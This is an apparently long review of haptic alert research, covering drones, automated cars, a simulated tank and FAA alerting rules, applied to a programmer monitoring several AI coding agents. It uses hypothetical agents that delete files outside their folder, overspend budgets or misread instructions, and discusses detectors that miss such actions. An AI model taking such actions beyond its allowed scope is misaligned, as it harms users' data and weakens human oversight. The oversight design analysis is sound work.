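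Participants corrected drifting drones 2.46 seconds sooner with the continuous signals (95% interval 1.21 to 3.70). They responded to late arrivals 1.74 seconds sooner with the brief ones (0.30 to 3.18). Donmez and colleagues conclude that continuous signals suit gradual changes and brief signals suit sudden events.

This is a sensible rule, but the signals differed in other ways that could explain both results. The continuous signal warned participants before a drone was ten degrees off course, whereas the brief signal came only at that point. For late arrivals, the brief signal was often stronger because it always filled all eight air pockets, while the continuous one filled as few as four.

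The result for late arrivals also depends on which responses the researchers counted. They excluded five that took between 34 and 42 seconds, four of them from the session with brief signals. Including those four among 44 responses would raise the average for brief signals by more than two seconds, while including the fifth would raise the average for continuous signals by less than one second. Brief signals would then lose most or all of their 1.74-second advantage.

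It was reasonable to exclude some of the five slow responses, since the vest seems to have malfunctioned at least once. But three of the five came from one participant, who had trouble feeling the vest at all. A supervisor who misses a two-second signal can't feel it later, but she may eventually notice a signal that stays on. The comparison of averages leaves out this advantage of a continuous signal.

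Misses were too rare to compare between sessions. Participants missed only one of 92 course deviations, in the session with brief signals, and none of the late arrivals. Neither the NASA-TLX scores nor the number of responses to the radio differed significantly. This pilot study used data from 12 people, and most of the participants belonged to the laboratory that ran it. It had no session without haptic signals, so it can't show whether adding touch helped.

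Most participants preferred the brief buzz on the wrist, and some thought that the continual buzzing slowed them down, although on average people were faster with it. As a compromise, several suggested that the wristband stay quiet until a drone passes a limit, then pulse more strongly the further the drone goes beyond it. This would probably be more tolerable over a full working day but would give less early warning.

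Some participants also waited for a haptic signal before checking the screen for what was wrong. Donmez and colleagues worry that this could be dangerous if the signalling system failed. For someone supervising agents, it could be dangerous even when the system works, because she would miss more of the harmful actions that the software doesn't detect. An experiment can't measure that risk if its signals cover every event.

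### Simple and complex patterns

Participants in the MIT study noticed the vest's signals easily but could not tell the three levels of priority apart. Other research suggests that people can interpret some detail if the code has few signals. In Katzman and Oron-Gilad's *Can you feel it?*, 20 people interpreted notifications while running a simulated mission with an unmanned ground vehicle. The experiment was part of an effort to build a "tactile taxonomy", a set of vibration messages for soldiers on foot.

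The same researchers, with Dana Rosenblum, went on to test how much detail is worth including. Rosenblum, Katzman and Oron-Gilad (2022), in *Keep it Clear and Simple*, ran two experiments that simulated a patrol in a self-driving ground vehicle. Participants looked out for threats while monitoring two supporting robots, one on the ground and one in the air. The researchers added three levels of vibration to the visual alerts:

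- The basic alert carried one easily understood piece of information and had a low threshold, so that it went off readily.
- The simple alert meant that a particular kind of event had occurred and had a higher threshold.
- The complex alert gave more specific information but took more effort to interpret.

Adding vibration to the visual alerts improved performance. The complex alerts did not worsen performance or increase perceived workload compared with the other two. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to use vibration to distinguish between kinds of problem, especially as the participants were already busy looking and listening.

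The result doesn't show that participants used the extra detail in the complex vibrations. The visual alerts were still there, so participants could have treated a complex vibration as a plain buzz and read the rest from the screen. Complex vibrations would then be harmless but no more useful than simple ones. Researchers could test this by occasionally sending a vibration that didn't match the screen, or by asking participants what a vibration meant before they looked at the screen.

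### What an AI agent could display on the skin

In a vehicle, a haptic display can vibrate on the left to signal a hazard on the left, and an automated steering system can move the supervisor's hand in the direction it steers. Deleting a file has no direction or force, so any link between software agents and places on the body would be arbitrary and would lose the main advantage of the Army's cues.

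An agent chooses an action, such as deleting 14 files, before the software carries it out, so the choice is something like a command that comes before its result. Showing the supervisor this choice in advance could give her time to stop the action, much as feeling the joystick gave Gilbert and colleagues' participants a slightly earlier idea of where the cursor was going. But the joystick worked as a display because its position had a simple relation to the target, which participants had learned by using the joystick themselves. No fixed formula connects "delete 14 files" to the agent's purpose, and a programmer has no bodily experience of deleting files that a vibration could recall. A haptic alert could signal that an irreversible action is about to happen, but the supervisor would have to read what the action was.

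Quantities are more promising. The MIT wristband worked because each drone had a planned path and the software could measure how far the drone was from it. Some parts of an agent's work have similar limits, such as a spending budget, a deadline or a maximum number of failed attempts. If the programmer allowed an agent $20, her wristband could stay quiet until the agent had spent $15, then pulse more often as spending approached the limit. Under the tentative rule from the MIT study, spending would get a continuous signal because it builds up gradually, and a deletion outside the folder would get a brief one because it happens all at once.

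Other kinds of drift are much harder to measure. The software could count the files that an agent changes outside its folder, but the count wouldn't reflect the harm done, since deleting one customer database is worse than deleting 200 temporary files. The software also can't measure whether an agent has misunderstood its instructions, because it has no planned path to compare with the agent's actions. Displaying something easy to count, such as spending against a budget, might even make matters worse if a programmer who felt no signal at the wrist assumed that the agent was doing the right task.

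Four agents would also have to send their pulses to the same wrist. In the MIT study, the strength of the pulses indicated how far a drone had drifted, and participants looked at the map to see which drone it was. If one agent stayed close to its limit all afternoon, its pulses could mask those of another. Graham and Cummings suspected a similar problem in an earlier experiment with sound, in which a continuous signal for drift seems to have drowned out the beeps for late arrivals. The later study avoided this by using a separate device for each kind of problem, but one of the devices was an inflatable vest, which few programmers would wear to work.

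Researchers could test such a display fairly with the three-group comparison from section two, using a bar that changes colour on the screen as the visual version and counting how many agents went over budget before anyone stepped in. They should also plant a few problems unrelated to spending, to see whether people with the wristband check the logs less often and miss more of these problems.

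## Driving experiments and what carries over to supervisory monitoring

People using a phone in an automated car respond far more reliably to a seat vibration than to a small warning icon. The driving experiments provide weaker evidence that vibration helps people decide what to do next, which is often the harder part of supervising an AI agent. Some results should still carry over, because noticing a signal is a similar problem in a car and at a desk.

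### How researchers measure a takeover

An automated car issues a takeover request when it can't handle something ahead, such as a broken-down vehicle in its lane or the end of the motorway. The driver of a Level 3 car can ignore the road until it does. A Level 2 car also steers and controls its own speed, but its driver must watch the road the whole time, so she is doing supervisory monitoring.

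Researchers time several stages of the response. The time until the driver's hands reach the wheel mainly shows how soon she noticed the request. The time until she brakes or steers also includes some of the time she spends deciding what to do, and the time until she changes lanes includes most of it. Researchers then measure how well she drives, often using the time to collision, which is the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. For a driver travelling at 100 km/h, the time to collision with a stationary car 167 metres ahead is six seconds.

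Another measure is how much the car's position in the lane varies. Low variation usually means steady steering, but a driver who stays in lane and hits the broken-down car would also have low variation.

If a take-over request indicates a direction, researchers also have to count wrong turns. In *Comparing spatially static and dynamic vibrotactile take-over requests in the driver seat*, Petermeijer, Cieler and de Winter (2017) set out to measure correct responses, reaction times, and eye and head movements for static and moving vibrations. Their 18 participants did one session without driving and others in a simulated automated car. This design can help distinguish people who can't feel the direction from those who feel it correctly but still steer the wrong way.

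### Seven ways to request a takeover

For *Multimodal warning design for take-over request in conditionally automated driving*, Yun and Yang recruited 41 people aged 22 to 33 to use a simulator built around a real car. The participants typed on a phone, watched videos, read cartoons or played a tablet game while the car drove itself at 100 km/h. After about four and a half to seven minutes, the car detected a broken-down vehicle and gave them six seconds to take over. The takeover request was a flashing icon in the head-up display, a beep, a vibration in the seat, or some combination of these.

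| Request | Reaction time (seconds) | Time to lane change (seconds) | Variation in lane position (metres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icon | 19.93 | 42.36 | 0.27 |
| Vibration | 2.11 | 8.13 | 1.63 |
| Beep | 2.20 | 7.76 | 1.36 |
| Icon and beep | 2.32 | 8.00 | 1.50 |
| Beep and vibration | 2.21 | 7.12 | 1.42 |
| Icon and vibration | 1.73 | 7.42 | 1.30 |
| All three | 1.75 | 7.19 | 1.26 |

The average of almost 20 seconds for the icon mixes reactions with misses. At 100 km/h, a car covers about 550 metres in that time, and the broken-down vehicle was 167 metres ahead. Drivers who didn't respond in time took over when the experimenter told them to. Yun and Yang don't report how many drivers missed the request. The misses probably also explain the low variation in lane position, since a car that never changes lanes hardly moves sideways.

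The experiment shows clearly that an icon 19 mm across isn't enough when drivers are looking at something else. A beep solved the problem about as well as a vibration did.

Yun and Yang's averages support a narrower claim than their conclusion that multimodal requests seem more effective than single ones. Drivers reacted no faster to the beep with vibration than to either one alone, and slightly slower to the icon with the beep than to the beep alone. The two fastest requests both combined the icon with vibration. They were significantly faster than the other requests that included a beep, but not significantly faster than vibration alone. The vibration may have made drivers look up, and the icon may then have shown them what it meant. The degrees of freedom in the analysis imply that it covered 28 of the 41 volunteers, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit from adding the icon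 to the vibration.

The same drivers also received requests 15 seconds before a motorway exit. Adding vibration to the icon and beep cut their reaction time from 2.28 to 2.01 seconds, but they changed lanes 0.61 seconds later. A later lane change isn't necessarily worse when 15 seconds are available, but the result shows that people can react to an alert sooner and still take longer to complete their response.

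In *Effect of multimodal takeover request issued through A-pillar LED light*, Hong and Yang (2022) tested 36 volunteers with eight combinations of lights beside the windscreen, an abstract sound or a spoken message, and vibration in the seat. Drivers reacted significantly faster with vibration, but their steering also deviated more, which may be a drawback. The lights had the same two effects, so the trade-off isn't limited to touch.

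Larger steering deviations may mean that drivers grabbed the wheel before they knew what to do, or that they changed lanes more decisively, which might be the right response. Yun and Yang's results partly fit the first explanation, because lane position varied significantly more with vibration alone than with the beep alone. It varied less when the icon accompanied the vibration, but the lights in the later experiment increased deviation. The two experiments used different visual signals and different measures of steering, so they don't establish whether a visual explanation steadies a startled driver.

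A programmer could make a similar mistake by responding quickly to a buzz and approving a request before reading it.

### Warnings in the driver's line of sight

If touch helps mainly by reaching people wherever they are looking, a visual warning should work about as well as a haptic one when it appears where they are already looking. *Evaluation of Multimodal and Multi-Staged Alerting Strategies for Forward Collision Warning Systems* (Ma, Li and Huang, 2022) provides some evidence for this. The study's 30 participants drove manually behind a car that braked hard, and received a warning when a collision was three seconds away.

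Participants braked after an average of 632 milliseconds without a warning, 568 with a dashboard warning, 510 with a tone, 472 with seat vibration and 457 with a head-up display. Combining all the warnings produced the fastest average, 448 milliseconds, but this wasn't significantly faster than the head-up display or the vibration alone. The dashboard and head-up warnings were both visual, but participants braked 111 milliseconds sooner with the head-up display.

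The combined warning left a larger safety margin, with an average time to collision of 2.05 seconds, compared with 1.84 for vibration and 1.80 for the head-up display. Participants rated the combination highest for usefulness but gave it a low score for user experience. Ma and colleagues suggest that the redundant signals made people tense and uncomfortable. That discomfort may be acceptable for a warning that prevents a crash, but it is harder to justify for a programmer who would feel, hear and see every routine permission request.

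The comparison with no warning probably overstates the benefit of all the warnings, because everyone did the drive without warnings first and had already seen the car ahead brake when they drove with them.

Ma and colleagues also tested a two-stage warning on the head-up display, whose first stage appeared when a collision was five seconds away. Measured from that point, drivers braked after 490 milliseconds with the two-stage warning and 733 with the single-stage one. Much of this gain must come from the earlier signal, because the single-stage warning had not yet appeared when timing began. Drivers still rated the two-stage system lower on usefulness and trust. A programmer might also dislike an early warning that an agent is nearing its budget, even if it helps her act in time.

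### Drivers who have to keep watching

Two experiments on partial automation come closer to supervision because the driver was responsible for monitoring the road throughout. The first, *Supporting the changing driver's task* (van den Beukel, van der Voort and Eger, 2016), gave 37 people a simulated traffic-jam assistant that worked below 50 km/h. Participants could use a tablet when they judged it safe.

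One of the three interfaces used only sounds, and another added icons behind the steering wheel. The third added coloured lights around the windscreen and side windows, on the side where attention was needed. When the driver had to intervene, its lights turned red and the front of the seat vibrated, which was meant to prompt braking.

In scenarios where only the driver's intervention could prevent a crash, drivers crashed in 7 of 48 cases with sound alone, 6 of 47 with icons, and 10 of 49 with lights and vibration. These differences weren't statistically significant and could easily be chance, but the results don't support the idea that a stronger combined signal helps people intervene.

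The third interface did much better when drivers only had to notice a hazard. As two motorways merged, 19 of 23 drivers detected the lights, while 9 of 22 detected the icon. But this warning was purely visual, so touch did not contribute to the result.

Seventeen participants found the third interface both attention-grabbing and annoying, and five said its urgent warning frightened them. Even so, 19 of the 34 people who named a favourite chose it. Van den Beukel and colleagues suspect that the combination of signals, or its unexpectedness, startled people enough to cancel out any benefit. The experiment can't show whether the vibration was responsible, because it always came with the red lights.

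In the second, longer experiment, 40 drivers aged 39 to 65 attended three sessions over three weeks (Monsaingeon, Caroux and colleagues, 2023, *Multimodal interface and reliability displays*). Half used an ordinary visual display. The others also saw a cloud that grew and turned from yellow to red as the automation approached its limits, along with a message explaining the problem. Their steering wheels became stiffer when the automation was steering and jerked three times when it stopped, and descending notes indicated which functions had stopped.

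The second group drove better after the automation stopped in fog, staying about 0.3 metres from the centre of the lane, compared with 0.43 for the other group. (The paper's text swaps the two groups' averages, but its table and interpretation agree with each other.) They did no better on sharp bends, on roads without markings or in traffic jams. If the jerks or sounds had caused the improvement in fog, we would expect some benefit on the bends too, where the driver also had to take over the steering. Monsaingeon and colleagues suggest that people in fog noticed the coloured cloud out of the corner of their eye without having to read the message.

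People who used the fuller interface understood better that the automation couldn't handle every bend, and their trust in it grew more between the first and last sessions. But they didn't drive better on the bends. Growing trust without better performance is worrying in a supervisor, who may start checking less.

### Why workload can rise or fall

Drivers using the fuller interface also rated their workload higher, at 21.6 on a scale from 0 to 60, compared with 16.2 for the ordinary display. Workload fell with practice in both groups, from an average of 21.4 to 16.6, but the gap between the interfaces didn't narrow significantly. The extra effort may have come from reading the messages, since drivers with the fuller interface looked at the instrument panel more before bends and missing road markings. We can't tell whether the haptic signals raised or lowered their workload.

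A virtual-reality experiment with simpler signals found the opposite effect. In *The impact of multisensory integration and perceptual load in virtual reality settings* (Marucci, Di Flumeri and colleagues, 2021), 18 men steered a car into floating spheres. In some of the three-minute runs, a beep, a belt vibration, or both indicated which side a sphere was on as soon as it appeared. The easy version had clear weather and 20 spheres, while the hard version had mist, rain and 40 spheres.

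Adding sound, vibration or both improved performance in the hard version and made no significant difference in the easy one. Multiple resource theory predicts this pattern, but a simpler explanation is again possible, that spheres are harder to see in mist, so a signal that shows where to look helps more there.

Marucci and colleagues measured workload with both the NASA-TLX and EEG. Theta waves at the front of the head tend to increase with mental effort, while alpha waves further back tend to decrease. The researchers trained a model on each person's EEG to distinguish plain driving from driving to hit visible spheres, then used it to score workload in the other runs. The EEG score was lower with vibration, with or without sound, than with visual targets alone. On the NASA-TLX, only the combination of all three senses lowered workload significantly.

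The two measures therefore give different results for vibration without sound. Adding vibration to the visual targets lowered the EEG index by almost as much as adding both vibration and sound, yet people didn't report significantly less effort. They may not have noticed a small reduction in effort. The index may also have picked up changes in brain activity unrelated to effort, because the computer was trained on runs without sound or vibration.

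In Aricò and colleagues' remote tower study, the EEG index rose with alerts, apparently because the alerts revealed events that controllers would otherwise have missed. Participants in Marucci and colleagues' study were already looking for every sphere, so the cues saved them some searching. A programmer might experience both effects on the same day if vibration alerts spared her from repeatedly checking four logs and later revealed a problem that she would have missed.

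### From a car to several agents

Remote operation of automated vehicles is a useful intermediate case between driving and supervising AI agents. Suppose an operator looks after six driverless taxis from a desk, and one stops at roadworks and requests permission to cross a solid line. She knows about traffic from her own driving, but she has the other taxis to watch too, and answering the request takes more thought than braking.

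A driver who feels a vibration knows which car needs her, but the operator still has to find out which taxi it is, and the programmer which agent. Vibration should also get both of them to look up, but the reaction times measured in drivers shouldn't carry over, because neither can respond properly until she has found the source. The interrupted task in driving experiments is also unimportant, such as watching a cartoon, whereas it matters if a programmer loses her place in a code review.

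The time available also changes which results matter. Excluding the icon, the slowest and fastest requests in Yun and Yang's experiment differed by 0.59 seconds, or about 16 metres at 100 km/h. Half a second rarely matters for a permission request, and an agent could delete 14 files before the programmer moved her hand, however quickly she felt the buzz. Results on whether people notice a request at all should therefore carry over, but small differences in speed between requests that nearly everyone notices should not. The remote operator has time to think if the car has stopped safely, but if she is steering it through a junction, her situation is much closer to an ordinary driver's.

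Van den Beukel and colleagues cite research in which people found urgent signals less annoying when the situation seemed to justify them. They consider touch less suitable for routine supervisory information, because even a mild vibration feels fairly urgent. This advice probably also applies to supervising AI agents. A strong buzz makes sense before an agent does something irreversible, but not before it installs a library.

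Most drivers have braked for an obstacle many times, whereas judging whether a deletion was a mistake takes thought. Even in a car, the fastest response isn't always the best when the problem is hard to understand. In one of van den Beukel and colleagues' scenarios, the vehicle ahead left the lane and the automation could no longer continue. With sound alone, 39% of drivers managed to take back control, after 4.3 seconds on average. With the light-based interface, 55% managed it, after 5.3 seconds on average. Neither difference was significant, but the example shows how an alert can have a shorter average response time and still help fewer people. The remote operator can draw on her knowledge of traffic, but the programmer may have to read the agent's plan, so results about quick braking are a poor guide to whether the programmer will make the right decision.

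A driver stays in contact with her seat, but a programmer can take off her watch or forget to charge it, and a remote operator can stand up from a vibrating chair. The benefit seen in driving experiments should carry over while the programmer is wearing her watch, but estimates of how many alerts people notice in a car seat would be too optimistic for her unless the software can detect that the watch is off her wrist and make a sound instead.

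Many of these experiments didn't include the background vibration of a real car. Yun and Yang's simulator had no moving platform at the time, and van den Beukel and colleagues' simulator didn't move. An office chair doesn't shake like a car either, so in this respect the results may carry over better to a quiet desk than to a real road. The programmer has a different source of interference, because her watch may also buzz for messages and calendar reminders. An alert that is easy to feel may then be hard to recognise. In Marucci and colleagues' run that used all three senses, people did well with the vibrating belt even though the steering wheel vibrated with the engine, but the two vibrations were on different parts of the body.

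Like the laboratory monitoring tasks, these experiments involve much shorter watches and many more alerts than real supervision. Yun and Yang's participants received nine requests in about two and a half hours. Van den Beukel and colleagues' participants had to intervene six times in about 45 minutes. Monsaingeon and colleagues' drivers encountered an event every 90 seconds, although most of these events didn't interrupt the automation. Liu and colleagues, who propose a steering wheel with inflatable silicone sacs, note that little is known about how haptic signals affect long-term performance over repeated takeovers.

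A programmer who gets two alerts a day won't be ready to respond, so the average reaction times from these experiments shouldn't carry over. The startle that some drivers reported might be at least as common at a desk, because the vibration would be less expected. Testing this would require long experiments with few alerts.

Finally, a driver can use the side a signal comes from to locate a hazard, but an agent's work has no left or right. The remote operator is again in between, because a signal on the left could refer to the left side of the taxi or of her desk. The programmer could borrow the principle behind van den Beukel and colleagues' lights, which is to put the visual signal next to the problem. Highlighting the line in the log where the deletions began would probably help her more than a vibration on one side of her body.

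### Testing the two tasks side by side

None of these driving experiments gave the same alerts to both drivers and people supervising several systems, so the comparison above is inferred from separate studies. The Cranfield study compared ground vehicles with drones, but both of its tasks were monitoring. Van den Beukel and colleagues tested supervision and intervention in the same drivers, but the seat vibrated only when the drivers needed to intervene.

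A direct test could use remote operation to change one thing at a time. The same people would take over a single simulated car, then a single car from a desk, then one of six cars from the desk, and then one of six software agents. In every task, they would receive the same number of alerts on a screen, a vibrating wristband, or both. The researchers would count misses and wrong responses separately and measure how well people did the work that each alert interrupted.

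If vibration prevented a similar share of misses in all four tasks, designers could rely on driving research when deciding how to attract a supervisor's attention. If it helped less with six cars than with one, the likely reason would be that people had to find the right car. A drop only in the last task would suggest that the difference between traffic and software was the cause. The researchers should also let the six cars stop safely and wait in half of the trials. Otherwise, they couldn't tell whether people made fewer mistakes because they understood the problem or because they had longer to think.

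## False alarms, alarm fatigue and rules for working systems

In most experiments so far, the alerts were almost always correct. At work, most alerts can be false even when the detector is good, and a vibration makes a false alert as hard to overlook as a true one. How much haptic alerts help a supervisor therefore depends on how often the alerts are correct and on what she does after many false ones.

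### Why alerts about rare events are mostly false

Suppose AI agents take 10,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful. A detector catches 95% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. On average, it raises:

- 10 × 0.95 = 9.5 correct alerts
- 9,990 × 0.02 = 199.8 false alerts

That makes about 209 alerts, of which 4.5% are correct. At 1,000 actions a day, the programmer from section one would get about 21 alerts, and roughly one of them would be correct.

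This detector catches a larger share of harmful actions than the one in section one and wrongly flags a smaller share of harmless ones. Yet 95% of its alerts are false, compared with 86% in section one, because harmful actions are rarer here, with a base rate of 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 100.

| Detector and base rate | Alerts | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 209 | 4.5% |
| Catches every harmful action | 210 | 4.8% |
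| Wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless actions | 19 | 49% |
| Same detector, but 100 harmful actions | 293 | 32% |

Flagging fewer harmless actions greatly raises the share of alerts that are correct, while catching the last few harmful actions barely changes it. Raising the alert threshold reduces false alarms, but it usually also makes the detector miss more harmful actions.

Adding a vibration changes none of these figures. Suppose the programmer notices and checks 70% of silent badges and 95% of badges that come with a buzz. Over 10,000 actions, she checks 2.4 more harmful actions and 50 more harmless ones with the buzz than without it. If each false alert takes two minutes to check, she spends about 42 minutes on false alerts for each extra harmful action she finds. That time is well spent if the action would have deleted a customer database, but not if it would have deleted a temporary file.

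The calculation also assumes that she keeps checking every buzz she notices. If false alarms led her to dismiss three in ten of those without reading them, she would check only 66.5% of all alerts, fewer than with the silent badges.

A designer could instead reserve vibration for the alerts most likely to be serious. If the software picked out 20 alerts that included 8 of the harmful actions, 40% of the vibrations would signal a harmful action, and the other 189 alerts could stay on the screen. This only works if the software can rank its alerts well.

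### Compliance and reliance

Joachim Meyer distinguishes two ways of depending on an alerting system. *Compliance* means acting when there is an alert, and *reliance* means taking no precautions when there isn't one. *Effectiveness of Concurrent Performance of Military and Robotics Tasks*, a book chapter from the US Army Research Laboratory, summarises his prediction that frequent false alarms reduce compliance and frequent misses by the detector reduce reliance.

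If the detector often gives false alarms, the programmer might dismiss the buzz about the customer database because the last twenty buzzes were about nothing. She would keep reading the logs herself if the detector often missed problems, and might catch some of them, but she would have less time for her own work. Both reactions are reasonable up to a point. Relying on the detector too much also causes trouble, such as when she treats a still wristband as proof that all is well.

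A stronger vibration can get her to notice an alert, but it gives her no better reason to comply with it.

Experiments with simulated drones only partly support Meyer's distinction. *The Effects of Imperfect Automation on Concurrent Performance of Gunner's and Robotic Operator's Tasks* (Chen and Terrence, 2008) reviews several by Stephen Dixon, Christopher Wickens and others. In two of them, false alarms mainly hurt the task the alerts were meant to help, while misses mainly hurt people's other work because people had to spend more time looking for problems themselves. But in a 2007 experiment, false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, while misses reduced only reliance. Dixon and his co-authors suggested that false alarms had damaged trust in the whole system. If that happened to the programmer, she would ignore many alerts and still feel she had to read the logs.

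Wickens and Dixon also pooled earlier results and found that alerts with a reliability below about 70% were worse than no alerts. Using that figure as a standard for AI agents would be a mistake. If reliability means the share of all judgements that are right, the detector in the example is 98% reliable, although 95% of its alerts are false, and a detector that never raised an alert would be 99.9% reliable. When harmful actions are this rare, the share of harmful actions caught and the share of alerts that are right are more useful to a designer.

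### Two kinds of faulty alert in a simulated tank

Chen and Terrence tested false-alarm-prone and miss-prone alerts on 24 students in a simulated tank. For 15 minutes at a time, each student looked for enemy soldiers and civilians around the tank, used a robot to search for more targets, and answered a spoken question every 33 seconds. In different versions of the robot task, students watched video while the robot drove itself, examined still images it sent back, or drove it with a joystick.

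Software alerted the students to possible enemy soldiers but never to civilians. Each alert showed the target's direction with a red dot on a diagram of the tank and a vibration from an eight-motor belt. Half of the students used a system that alerted them to all 10 enemy soldiers but also raised 8 false alerts. The other half used a system that raised no false alerts but missed 8 of the 10 soldiers. Each system was right on 12 of 20 occasions (60%), and the students knew that the alerts were unreliable.

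These are the averages across the three robot tasks:

| Measure | False-alarm-prone | Miss-prone |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy soldiers found | 66% | 55% |
| Civilians spotted | 36% | 49% |
| Robot's targets found | 77% | 76% |
| Questions answered correctly | 78% | 83% |

None of these overall differences was significant, but students didn't simply follow the alerts. The false-alarm-prone system gave a visual and a touch alert for every enemy soldier, yet students didn't find a third of them. With the miss-prone system, which alerted them to only two soldiers in ten, they found more than five in ten.

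Students' workload scores on the NASA-TLX rose from 61 when they only watched the robot's video to 78 when they drove the robot. The type of alert made no overall difference to workload.

### Why the same alerts suited some people and not others

The effect of each fault depended on attentional control, the ability to concentrate and switch between tasks. Chen and Terrence measured it with a questionnaire and split the students into higher-scoring and lower-scoring halves. The lower-scoring students found more enemy soldiers and more of the robot's targets with the false-alarm-prone alerts. The higher-scoring students found more of the robot's targets with the miss-prone alerts. The two published accounts differ on how well the higher-scoring students found enemy soldiers. According to the 2008 report, they did better with miss-prone alerts, but according to the later chapter, they did about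 equally well with either type.

Chen and Terrence suggest that the lower-scoring students had trouble handling several tasks at once and so relied on the alerts. This worked well when every enemy soldier triggered an alert and badly when most did not. The higher-scoring students trusted themselves more. They ignored some alerts when many were false, and searched on their own when the system missed many soldiers.

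This fits the results, but splitting 24 students by type of alert and questionnaire score leaves only about six in each group. The questionnaire also measures how well people think they control their attention, which may differ from how well they actually do. Both accounts report a similar pattern for civilians as significant, but the published statistic (F = 3.6, with 1 and 16 degrees of freedom) is below the usual threshold of about 4.5.

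Lower-scoring students with miss-prone alerts missed more enemy soldiers as the robot task got harder. If that holds more widely, supervisors are most likely to take the absence of an alert to mean that nothing is wrong when they are busiest. Asking people how much they trust the alerts would also be a poor way to predict who will do this, because the lower- and higher-scoring students gave similar ratings.

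The experiment provides some support for letting each supervisor set their own alert threshold, but it can't show whether people would choose the setting that suits them.

Overall, 41% of students relied mostly or entirely on the vibrations and 36% on the red dots. Chen and Terrence also measured spatial ability, with tests such as comparing rotated cubes. Students with higher scores tended to favour the vibrations over the dots (a correlation of 0.51), and they also found more enemy soldiers. They may have had less trouble turning a buzz at the waist into a direction on the screen.

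If that is the reason, the preference may not apply to AI agents, since a buzz that means "check your agents" has no direction to work out. We also can't tell whether students would have done better with only the signal they preferred, because every alert used both. Chen and Terrence think touch would be more effective even for people with low spatial ability, since it would leave their eyes free, but they didn't test this.

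### The events that no alert covers

The civilians in these scenarios are a good stand-in for the harmful actions that an agent's software doesn't detect. The Army chapter also describes an earlier experiment in which 20 students did similar tasks with perfectly reliable alerts. The alerts helped them find more enemy soldiers and lowered their workload, but the students spotted 28% of civilians with the alerts, compared with 45% without them.

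They spotted the fewest civilians when the alerts came by vibration alone, and significantly more when a visual cue accompanied the vibration. This is probably because the visual cue appeared on the same screen as the civilians, so people looked there more often. Someone who trusted the belt had little reason to look at that screen between vibrations.

This is the clearest sign so far of a drawback that studies of alerts often leave out. A vibration that lets the programmer stop watching four logs may keep her from missing some of the 9.5 harmful actions that the detector catches, but it may also make her less likely to notice the ones it doesn't catch. The vibration is probably still worth using in the example, where the detector misses only one harmful action in 20, but it might not be if the detector missed half.

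### Alarm fatigue

In hospitals and control rooms, the long-term version of this problem is called alarm fatigue. People who hear alarms all day, most of which need no action, respond more slowly or stop responding. Even accurate alarms can have this effect if nobody needs to act on them. These are called nuisance alarms, and an example is an agent's fiftieth request to run the same harmless test. The approval fatigue described in section one is similar.

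The students in the Army experiments each did only three or six 15-minute scenarios, too few to show how people's behavior changes over months. *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance for aircraft manufacturers, draws on longer experience. It warns that frequent false or nuisance alerts increase pilots' workload and reduce their confidence in the system, and that pilots may then ignore a real alert. The warning is based on the practical judgment of the agency and the industry, and it agrees with Meyer's prediction about compliance.

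Moving alarms to vibrating wristbands could reduce alarm fatigue or make it worse. A wristband interrupts only the person responsible instead of everyone in the room, so each person might get far fewer irrelevant alarms. But if that person missed an alarm, nobody else would notice it. And if most of their alarms were still false, they might tolerate the vibrations for less time than they would a background sound.

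A trial in a real workplace would need a lot of data to settle this. In the example, the detector catches about 19 harmful actions in a month of 20 working days. To tell a miss rate of 30% from one of 20% by the usual statistical standards, researchers would need about 290 such actions with each type of alert. Collecting them would take a month with 15 supervisors wearing the wristband and 15 working without it. Researchers could get results sooner by planting extra harmful actions, but the alerts would then be right more often than in ordinary work, which would hide the fatigue they wanted to study.

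They would also need to record how often people took the wristband off, because a supervisor who stops wearing it no longer responds to any of its alerts.

### When an aircraft alert must reach two senses

Regulators have to decide which alerts deserve a second sense before all the evidence is in. For large US aircraft, the FAA's *14 CFR 25.1322 amendment 131* (2022) makes the decision depend on urgency:

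| Alert | When the crew must know | When the crew must respond | Senses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Immediately | Immediately | At least two |
| Caution | Immediately | Afterwards | At least two |
| Advisory | No immediate awareness needed | Possibly later | Normally one |

The two-sense requirement is in the rule itself, while the single sense for advisories comes from the FAA's guidance. Manufacturers may choose any combination of sight, hearing and touch, so the rule permits vibration but doesn't require it. The FAA describes the typical combination as visual and aural, but its guidance accepts a tactile alert as one of the two. The stick shaker, a tactile alert pilots already know, vibrates the control column when an aircraft is close to stalling.

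The current rule took effect on January 3, 2011, and replaced one from 1977 that prescribed coloured lights. The manufacturer Cessna agreed that warnings should reach two senses but didn't think every caution needed to. In the notice that introduced the rule, also called *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010), the FAA replied that pilots must know about warnings and cautions immediately, and that a second sense helps ensure they do. An industry advisory committee and the US accident investigators supported the requirement.

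That reasoning matches the take-off experiment by Cun and colleagues, where adding a sound or a vibration to a flashing alarm prevented misses just after a routine step. It gives no reason to prefer touch to sound. False alarms also give Cessna's objection some force, because a false caution is harder to ignore when it reaches two senses.

The same FAA rule addresses that risk by requiring manufacturers to design alerts to minimise the effects of false and nuisance alerts, and in particular to prevent inappropriate or unnecessary ones. Cessna and the European Aviation Safety Agency worried that nobody could prevent such alerts entirely. The FAA answered that it wanted manufacturers to build prevention into the design process. A trade association feared that the standard for "minimise" would keep changing, and the FAA agreed that it would, since it expects manufacturers to adopt better methods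 as they appear.

### Borrowing the aircraft rules for AI agents

These rules don't bind makers of coding agents, but the three categories fit such agents fairly well. A deletion in progress outside the agent's folder would be a warning and spending close to the budget would be a caution, and both would justify a vibration. A request for permission to install a library would be an advisory, which could wait on the screen without one.

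Deciding which category an action belongs to is the hard part. Aircraft engineers can list most of the important failures before the aircraft flies, but a developer can't list every harmful thing an agent might do, and the same command may be routine in one folder and disastrous in another.

Aircraft alerts must also give the crew the information they need to identify the problem and decide what to do. A plain vibration can't do that alone.

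Several more detailed requirements would help against alarm fatigue at a desk:

- Pilots must be able to acknowledge an alert and silence its attention-getting part, unless the alert has to be continuous. The programmer should be able to stop the buzzing without losing the message.
- When a fault in the alerting system sets off a distracting alert, pilots need a way to suppress it that they can't use by accident or out of habit, and the cockpit must show clearly that they have done so. Many watches let the wearer mute everything with a tap and then forget about it.
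- An alert must disappear once the condition has ended. If an agent restores the files by itself, the warning should give way to an entry in the log.
- The guidance recommends combining several related alerts into one. Fourteen deletions by the same agent should produce one buzz, not 14.
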